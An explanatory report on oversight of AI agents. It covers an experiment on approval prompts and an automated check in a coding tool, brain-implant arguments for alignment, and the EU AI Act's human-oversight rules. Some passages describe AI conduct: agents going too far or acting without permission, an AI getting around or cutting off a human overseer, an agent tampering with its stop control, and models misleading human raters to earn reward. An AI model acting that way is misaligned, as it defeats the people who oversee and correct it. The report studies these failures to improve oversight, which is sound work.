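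Older research makes fatigue plausible. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a paper on people who review AI-written code, cites studies in which people's attention declined during long periods of monitoring and they responded less to alarms after repeated false ones. An approval prompt resembles an alarm that is almost always false. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the makers of the rival coding tool Cursor, Gomes and McPeak also observe that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues found that 400 reviewers of agents' finished code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience, though the code may have improved.

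### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

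The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), so their overreliance was 86.4%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how many commands only the check or only the person blocked, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
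| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, they would stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check would stop alone, and 76 points more than the person would.

People also blocked only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, people would have blocked about 16 of the check's 116 misses instead of six. Perhaps some commands were hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

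All the swapped commands were dangerous, so the experiment could not measure how often people or the check would wrongly block safe ones. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate internal test that Anthropic reported in March, an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. That is worse than the 11% the check missed in the experiment, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

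The result depends heavily on how the person and the check share the decision. If the check flagged suspicious commands and a person made the final decision on each, only commands that the check flagged and the person rejected would be blocked. Based on the testers' answers, that would be 137 of 1,053, or 13.0%, which is slightly worse than having no check.

People would probably be more careful if they saw fewer prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 commands, a person would then review only the 89 dangerous ones and roughly 400 safe ones that were flagged. About 18% of the prompts would warrant a refusal, up from 0.1% if the person reviewed every command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar system that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, had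 started to build. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. Anthropic's experiment did not test an arrangement like this.

### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Even early in a session, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within a session explains only part of the problem, and shorter sessions alone would not make the prompts reliable.

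A more important limit is that the testers were not working on their own code. They lost almost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so under the inequality for when checking is worthwhile, they gained little by reading each command carefully. Developers protecting their own projects might do better than 13.6%. On the other hand, the test may have been easier than real work, because the testers knew they were being watched and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. A mistake in real work can be harder to recognise, such as an agent deleting a colleague's job because its name resembles the user's.

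Anthropic was also testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. In its announcement, it promotes auto mode by saying that users at companies submit about 25% more code changes with it. A slight bias couldn't explain the gap between the 800 commands that only the check blocked and the six that only a person blocked. But the choice of commands could have affected the size of the gap, and the result applies to only one design of prompt.

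Anthropic also offers weaker evidence from real work. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged cases of serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would have the higher rate. Users also chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for work on live databases, those sessions would have contained more opportunities for serious harm in either mode.

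### Automated review by default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026 and became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless a setting changes this. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

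Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers use. In March it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment does not contradict this, because it measured how testers handled a stream of mostly routine prompts, not how an engineer reviews one important change to a familiar system.

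The documentation also lists manual approval as best for "sensitive work" and "unfamiliar code". The advice about unfamiliar code is harder to defend, because a developer who doesn't know the code is less able to tell what a command will affect. Manual approval may also bury an important prompt among dozens of trivial ones. Developers can avoid this by writing rules that make Claude Code ask before particular actions, such as a deployment, even in auto mode.

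In February Anthropic argued that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment supports that argument in settings where most actions are harmless. It is not evidence against requiring approval for a few irreversible actions, or against laws that require people to be able to intervene.

Outside reaction to the new default has been cautious. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

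Limits of this kind don't depend on anyone reading a prompt. An agent without the password to a live database cannot delete it, even if the developer is too tired to check its actions carefully. Passi and Singh also favour setting limits before the agent starts, but warn that users then have to anticipate what might go wrong. Each new thing the agent needs to do may also require another change to its permissions. Anthropic gives this as a drawback of running Claude Code in an isolated environment, which it otherwise describes as safe.

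## Brain implants and the case for a faster link to AI

A brain-computer interface takes the user's commands from brain activity, whereas every interface discussed so far takes them from a keyboard or mouse and puts text or pictures on a screen. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that such an interface would help keep people and advanced AI aligned.

### What implants read

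The fastest devices are implants in clinical trials for people who cannot move or speak normally. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls his speech muscles. When he tries to speak, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons. Every 80 milliseconds, software estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

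He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute and also moved a cursor by imagining hand movements. He rated 53.3% of his sentences exactly right and corrected another 12.9% himself. Most of the rest were classed as "close," a category that included "very decision because you will see so many jokes". When he copied sentences from a screen, the newest software got 99.2% of the words right.

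Neuralink announced a higher speed in October 2026. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026). Neuralink has not said what the task was or whether the speed lasted. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that in another trial, a person with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers. The ordinary speeds below come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

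| Way of communicating | Words per minute |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one person's first week | 75 |
| Speech implant at home, long-term average | 56 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 |
| Implant typing by attempted finger movement | 22 |

Implants compare better with ordinary devices for moving a cursor. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink participants have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically manage with a mouse. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely.

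All these devices read attempted or imagined movements, not opinions or goals. Speech implants send nothing back into the brain, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Another review, *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), reports that accuracy can fall over time and that software that works for one person often works poorly for another.

### Musk's three premises

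Musk set out his argument in a 2024 interview, available in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. It has three premises:

1. People exchange information with machines very slowly. Musk puts their average over a day at less than one bit per second, while computers can exchange trillions.
2. This slowness would leave people unable to direct advanced AI. Even a friendly system would get bored waiting for them to finish, and for the AI it would be "like talking to a tree".
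3. A faster link would solve the problem. Musk describes Neuralink's long-term aim as improving "AI human symbiosis" by increasing bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries per second.

Musk made the safety claim more directly in September 2026. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he argued that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment between people and machines. Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues what people want it to.

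The first premise, that people are far slower than computers, is correct, but the daily average is misleading. Musk points out that nobody produces 86,400 tokens in the 86,400 seconds of a day, which treats a token as one bit. A word probably carries more, perhaps 10 bits. On that assumption, someone who speaks 15,000 words a day averages about 1.7 bits per second. But that person spends most of the day asleep or with nothing to say, and a faster link wouldn't change that. During conversation at 160 words a minute, the rate is about 27 bits per second.

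The second premise does not follow from the first. A one-bit signal can stop a machine that obeys it. A judge's one-word ruling can bind a company of 50,000 people because other institutions will enforce it. Whether an AI system obeys depends on its goals and on what it can do without permission. If it might stop obeying because people are slow, faster communication would not fix the underlying problem with its goals or its ability to act without permission.

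### Where an overseer's time goes

Suppose an agent produces 100,000 words and an overseer reads 250 words a minute. Reading it all takes 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes. The overseer then dictates 320 words of corrections at 160 words a minute, which takes two minutes. An implant that sent those corrections ten times as fast would cut the total from 402 minutes to 400.2, a saving of less than half a percent. At Neuralink's 75 words a minute, sending the corrections would take longer than dictating them.

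A link that carried text into the brain could save much more only if transmission is what slows reading, and it probably isn't. A screen can show a whole page at once, and the eyes can take it in long before the reader has followed the sentences. Social Capital, an investment firm, estimates on a page promoting the technology that the brain takes in about a billion bits per second. The figure is rough, but at 10 bits a word, reading uses only about 42 bits per second. If comprehension sets the pace, a link ten times as fast would deliver the agent's output in 40 minutes, but the overseer would still need more than six hours to think it through.

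The earlier experiments support this, because more bandwidth would not have helped the people who missed problems in them. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands had each command in front of them, and the participant who missed the error in the pizza order could have counted the items on the screen.

Speed matters more when someone already knows what is wrong and has to stop the agent in time. Even then, an implant saves only the time it takes to press a key, which is usually less than the time it takes to notice the problem. A faster link might also encourage people to give fuller instructions, which could prevent some misunderstandings. But people who can talk can already dictate instructions, and ordinary speech is about twice as fast as Neuralink's reported result.

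### What the companies promise

Neuralink's stated mission combines a medical aim, restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today, with a product aim, unlocking "human potential tomorrow". The AI safety claim comes from Musk, who said in 2018 that the ultimate goal was a "long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence", according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). The safety measure in Neuralink's speech trial concerns the patient. The trial will recruit about six people, and its main outcome is the number of adverse events from the device or surgery within 12 months.

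Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* reports that Neuralink has also shown a participant calling up the AI agent Grok by thought and giving it a task. This could mean a great deal to someone who can't use a keyboard. But the demonstration does not show that the participant can supervise Grok any better than a keyboard user can, and recognition errors could make supervision worse. If 5.8% of words are wrong and the errors are independent, a ten-word command would be entirely correct only 55% of the time, so the user would need to check it before the agent acted.

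Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Merge Labs*). Its first line of research uses ultrasound to detect the behaviour of neurons, with proteins to strengthen the signal (Core Memory, *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*). OpenAI also invested, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, which is a product claim. It also describes Merge's approaches as "safe", but this refers to the brain interface, not the behaviour of AI.

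In 2017, Altman made a safety argument for merging with AI. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, and that merging was therefore "probably our best-case scenario". *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), an essay by a researcher at Conduit, quotes the passage. OpenAI does not repeat the argument when explaining its investment.

Conduit is trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery. Bashkansky calls this "literally a human-in-the-loop vision" in which AI empowers people instead of replacing them. This is closer to a safety claim than anything in the other two companies' mission statements, but the evidence in the essay is about decoding. Each tenfold increase in the hours of training data raises the similarity between the model's predictions and its targets by the same amount.

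In the essay's scenario for 2027, a headband sends the wearer's decoded thoughts to an AI agent every ten seconds. While the wearer makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch meeting prompts the agent to start updating a chart. Bashkansky presents this as a convenience, but it suggests a new risk, because the agent acts without the wearer deciding to give an order. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, also report that hearing speech can activate a brain-computer interface by mistake. An agent connected to such a device might act on something its user had only overheard.

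### Three ways a brain link might reduce risk

The philosopher Robert Long divides the possible uses of brain-computer interfaces for AI safety into three categories: enhancing people, merging people with AI, and supplying brain data to train AI on human values.

Enhancement would reduce risk if it improved people's judgement and helped safety research more than it helped the race to build more powerful systems. Current implants restore communication, but nobody has shown that they make users better at judging an AI's work. Teaching people a model's concepts, as the AlphaZero researchers tried to do, aims at the same benefit without an implant. In the essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav doubts that safety researchers would get special access to implants. Suppose safety research needs ten more years and dangerous AI is eight years away. If implants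 double the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in four years and the safety work is finished in five, which is still too late.

Merging is harder to assess because its supporters rarely explain what it is. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. niplav found no clear account of how this would make AI safer and worked out some possibilities. A person's brain might score the outcomes an AI proposes, do the AI's long-term planning, or overrule its choices. In each case, an AI whose goals differed from the person's would have a reason to get around the person or cut the connection. Merging would therefore reduce risk only if the AI already accepted human control or had no means of escaping it, and by then other methods would have removed most of the risk.

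Musk compares AI and people to two parts of the brain. The cortex, which thinks and plans, is much more intelligent than the limbic system, which drives hunger and desire, yet much of the cortex's effort goes into satisfying those drives. An AI might serve people in the same way. But the two parts of the brain evolved in one body, and neither survives without the other. Linking a person to an AI system would not create that dependence.

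Supplying brain data is the most modest of the three ideas, and needs a device that only reads brain activity. Developers already train models on people's ratings, and a brain signal might reveal doubts that a rating leaves out. This would reduce risk if researchers could decode those doubts, if the signal added something that a more detailed questionnaire could not, and if it reflected what people want after careful thought. Today's implants in movement areas are not designed to decode such doubts. On the third condition, niplav considers it unlikely that the brain stores ultimate values separately from plans and habits.

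The last condition is the hardest to meet. In the experiment where training on predicted human ratings led people to accept 65% of wrong answers to reading questions, the judges presumably meant their approval, so a perfect brain scan would have recorded it as sincere. A model rewarded for producing a particular brain response might also learn to produce it by misleading people, as models can with ratings.

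No known experiment has tested whether a brain-computer interface makes AI safer by any of these routes. The trials measure communication, cursor control and medical complications, and participants are not asked to catch an AI's mistakes. Burns's talk *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* proposes using these interfaces for real-time oversight and faster intervention within five years, but it is a research plan and reports no results.

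### Objections to merging

A brain link to an AI system may also let the system influence its user. Fortune (2022) objected that superintelligent machines could use Musk's two-way link to control people. niplav adds that people have had long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent straight to its neurons. Building devices that only read from the brain, as current speech implants do, prevents direct control, though the AI could still learn a lot about its user's weaknesses. It also gives up the faster input that Musk's argument needs. In the 2024 interview he described a second Neuralink product, Blindsight, that would stimulate the visual cortex to let blind people see, so companies do intend to write to the brain as well. Direct exchange of thoughts is much further off. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues,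 2026) places it last of five stages of future development.

Another objection is that the person may contribute little. Once an AI system is better than people at a task, waiting for a person slows it down, and companies that leave the person out may outcompete the others. niplav argues that an implant offers only a constant advantage. If it doubles how fast a person can supervise an AI, the benefit disappears when the AI becomes twice as fast. Musk would reply that people supply "will" or purpose, not computing power. This is a reasonable division of labour, since somebody has to decide what the AI is for. But it weakens the case for a faster link, because a person can describe a purpose in a few pages. The difficulty is getting the system to interpret those pages correctly and keep to them.

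The devices may also arrive too late. Musk suggested in 2024 that a link might reach a megabit per second in five years. Neuralink's best reported cursor speeds in January 2026 were a little over 10 bits per second, about 100,000 times slower. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for a rival implant, but that is a benchmark of the device, not of how fast a person communicates. Musk would consider implants for healthy people only after thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk, and Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026.

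Supporters can reply that devices without surgery could spread much faster, and that AI will speed up the research, as OpenAI expects. Bashkansky, who is building such a product, makes the optimistic prediction that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thought. Even if that is right, a headband that only reads brain signals would let people give orders sooner without helping them understand what the agent had done.

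## What law and official guidance require of oversight interfaces

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring decisions, to include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), South Africa, Argentina, Uganda and Bahrain already require people to take part in decisions made with AI, though their laws are less detailed than the EU's.

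### Which systems, and from when

A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III. These include education, policing, border control, access to public benefits and recruitment. The classification depends mainly on what the maker intends the system for. A chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday is not high-risk, and a coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it can delete a company's files.

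Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, cites a lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

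The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

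Suppose an employer uses a tool to rank 400 job applications and plans to interview the top 20. The first column below summarises what the system must let its overseer do under Article 14. The other columns show only one way of meeting these requirements, because the article prescribes no particular design.

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider could build | What the employer would have to arrange |
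| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for different kinds of application, and an alert when the tool cannot read a CV | Training on those limits, and someone to deal with the alerts |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice cases with wrong rankings, and a screen that shows the CV before the score | Regular practice, and enough time to read CVs |
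| Interpret the output correctly | The parts of the CV that affected the score, and whether 82 is meaningfully better than 80 | Recruiters who know what the job requires |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Controls for moving an applicant, hiding the ranking or withdrawing a rejection | Authority to use them without a manager's permission |
| Intervene, or stop the tool safely | A stop button that halts rankings and rejection emails but keeps every application | A manual process that can take over |

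An override control helps only with the applications that the recruiter opens. A recruiter who reads just the top 20 can reject a weak candidate the tool ranked highly, but will never see a strong one it ranked 300th. If ten of the other 380 applicants are strong, reading a random 38 of those applications gives about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. The interface could offer such a sample, but the employer would have to pay for the recruiter's time.

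Stopping the tool could also cause every applicant to be rejected, if other software automatically rejects those who have no score. For this tool, a safe state means that no rejections go out until a person has taken over.

Most mistakes call for a less drastic response than shutting the system down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that an intervention should usually be a temporary exception, after which the system can resume. For a single decision, a person might reject the output, modify it, or change the data or threshold behind it. A recruiter who notices that the tool marks people down for career breaks could rerun the ranking for this vacancy without that factor, instead of moving 30 applicants by hand. Article 14 allows such controls but does not explicitly require them.

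The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because people can be aware of a bias and still act on it. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in AI literacy, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A provider might try to comply by displaying a banner that warns recruiters that rankings can be wrong. Practice cases would probably help more, because recruiters would learn which errors they miss.

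Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Separate checks can catch more false matches than a second reviewer who simply follows the first. If each reviewer passes 40% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% get past both, compared with 40% if the second copies the first.

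### Standards and guidelines still in draft

The Act leaves most of the practical detail to technical standards, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that conforms to the standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

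CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, reports that it took legal effect on 14 October. EN 18286 covers how a provider manages quality, not how people oversee the system.

The standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. It also includes sections on how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, how to handle overload, and testing for automation bias. If the final version requires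 such tests, providers will have to do more than Article 14's wording about awareness requires.

The process for developing these standards is controversial. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track that skips the final vote if the initial consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

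The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on how to comply is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

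### Spain's guideline on human oversight

Spain's AI supervisory agency gives more practical advice in a non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The agency makes the provider responsible for supplying the interface and notes that interfaces for monitoring AI are usually at an early stage. It recommends that interfaces suit everyone who deals with the system. In one example, a system helps officials award social aid. The officials would see how accurate its predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. Families would learn why they received a certain amount, or what would have to change for a refused application to succeed.

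AESIA's most useful proposal is a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system to deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in training to find out who catches them. In an example about an insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the problem, mark it as an error and enter the right dose. The mode works only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in real use could hurt a patient. However, doctors who know they are in a test may be more alert than usual.

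The guide is less convincing on when people should approve decisions. It distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" oversight, where a person approves each action before it happens, from "human-on-the-loop" oversight, where a person reviews actions afterwards and can reverse them. It usually recommends advance approval for high-risk systems, even when there are many actions. That makes sense for a doctor checking one patient's dose, but someone who gets hundreds of similar requests a day is likely to start approving them out of habit, as happened with Claude Code's prompts.

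AESIA also wants systems to record both the AI's proposal and the person's final decision. An employer could use these records to find recruiters who never disagree with the tool, but would then have to check whether the tool had been right.

### Legibility for agents in the Singapore Consensus

Article 14 covers an agent only when its purpose is high-risk. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, addresses agents in general, but it is guidance, not law. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the report as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the ninth is legibility.

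Bengio and colleagues define legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to the people who run it, use it or are affected by it. They contrast this with auditability, the ability to reconstruct what the agent did. A log with 59 entries may allow that reconstruction without presenting the agent's decision-making in terms these people can understand.

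They recommend that developers build interfaces that combine a summary of the agent's plan, a log of each tool's inputs and outputs, and indicators of whether the agent followed its rules. Deployers should decide which consequential decisions the interface flags as they happen. For example, an agent screening job applications might decide to skip every CV in an unusual format. That decision would appear somewhere in the log, but an alert would let the recruiter object before any rejections went out.

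This definition covers how an interface presents the agent's decisions, not whether people catch more errors. An interface could have presented the pizza order clearly and still repeated the agent's false count. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is not always faithful. The most valuable part of their advice is therefore to record the tools' real inputs and outputs, which the user can compare with the agent's own account.

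Bengio and colleagues base their tenth principle, human oversight, on the view that people cannot approve every step of a long task. They call for human decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk and whether anyone can undo it. This approach fits the evidence on approval prompts better than AESIA's advice does. They would also relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which is risky because an agent can appear reliable when nobody has noticed its mistakes.

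The companion report also cites a recommendation from Singapore's government that a stop control run separately from the agent, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but does not mention this protection.

### Regulating agents through their interfaces

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose making some of these features compulsory. They argue that a control on the screen needs a working function behind it, so a law that requires the control also forces developers to build the function. Several countries already require marketing emails to include a one-click unsubscribe button. From an analysis of 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues identified six features that regulators could require:

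- A step-by-step display of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions.
- Controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it.
- A "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites such as a bank's.
- Rules that the user can write, including when the agent must ask for approval.
- A memory that the user can inspect and edit.
- A display of whether the agent is working in an isolated environment and whether that isolation is holding.

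They suggest starting with the features that developers have the least commercial reason to offer. Many products already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report whether the agent's isolated environment is still intact.

The proposal is strongest for functions that an inspector can test directly, for example by deleting a fact from an agent's memory and checking whether the agent still uses it, or by pressing the stop button mid-task. Displays of reasoning are harder to regulate because the reasoning may be unfaithful, and watch mode cannot make anyone pay attention. Feng and colleagues recognise both problems, and compare watch mode to the requirement that Tesla drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which a driver can obey while thinking about something else. They did not test whether any of the six features helps people catch errors, but they recommend measuring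 how such rules affect users in case the rules backfire.

### The objection to mandated oversight

Critics of Article 14 object that it relies on human oversight without evidence that such oversight works. An overseer could have all five required abilities and still accept most of a system's wrong outputs. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands could read each one and had a button to refuse it. Requiring oversight could even increase risk if the presence of an overseer persuades an employer to use a tool it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

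Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to a mismatch in responsibility, because the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias but the bias appears at the deployer's workplace. The bias is also hard to prove. A recruiter who accepts the tool's top 20 applicants may have deferred to it or agreed with it, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that the law should hold both providers and deployers accountable.

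McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer should be or how to enforce the requirement, and that existing systems penalise people who override them. The Spanish guide and the draft standard partly address the first complaint, but whether people are penalised for overrides is largely up to employers. If every override requires ten minutes of paperwork and counts against a hiring target, a recruiter has a good reason to accept the system's ranking.

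The best defence of Article 14 is that it requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", so having a person present is not enough. If recruiters cannot catch a tool's errors with the interface its provider supplies, the provider has arguably broken the law. On this reading, experiments in which oversight fails are a reason to reject particular products, not to abandon the requirement. Article 14 also treats oversight as especially important for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, have been applied, so it does not rely on overseers to catch everything. The power to override a decision is useful even if overseers rarely find errors on their own. For example, if a rejected applicant complains that the tool misread a degree, someone has to be able to put that person back on the list.

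This defence is convincing for controls that let people reverse a decision or stop a system, but less so for the claim that overseers will notice errors. The Act sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch, and providers of recruitment tools generally assess their own compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily measure whether oversight is effective. Unless the final standard requires providers to test this, a provider could claim to comply by supplying a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button.

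## How to test whether an interface makes AI use safer

An inspector can quickly check that a stop button exists, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a new display helps people catch more of an AI system's errors. Many experiments on these tools lacked something important, such as a control group, a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, or consequences for participants who made mistakes.

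Suppose an accounts department uses an agent to prepare payments to suppliers, and a clerk approves or rejects each one. A developer offers a tool that shows the relevant lines of the original invoice beside the payment. The company could run a trial like the one below to find out whether the tool makes payments safer.

### The harm, the users and the work

Testing starts with naming the harm, because the harm determines what to measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For clerks who approve an AI agent's payments, the harm is money sent to the wrong account or in the wrong amount, so the main measure should be how many wrong payments they approve. Clerks' opinions of the tool and their ability to predict what the agent will do can't replace this measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading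 in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warned about both substitutes.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most experiments on oversight as artificial checking tasks with indirect measures, and notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. A trial of an interface for approving payments should therefore recruit people who approve payments for a living and give them their usual software, supplier records and deadlines.

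The time limit in a test matters a great deal because it changes the task participants are doing. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

How people get information also matters in a test. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of AI-assisted diagnosis use written cases, in which somebody has already collected the facts. In that study, physicians received AI suggestions while still questioning a simulated patient.

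### Seeding errors at a realistic rate

Researchers can score clerks' decisions only if they know which payments are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors. Planting many errors provides more data, but people behave differently when errors are common.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts. It doesn't show how often that would happen in a hospital, which would probably stop using an AI that was wrong 30% of the time.

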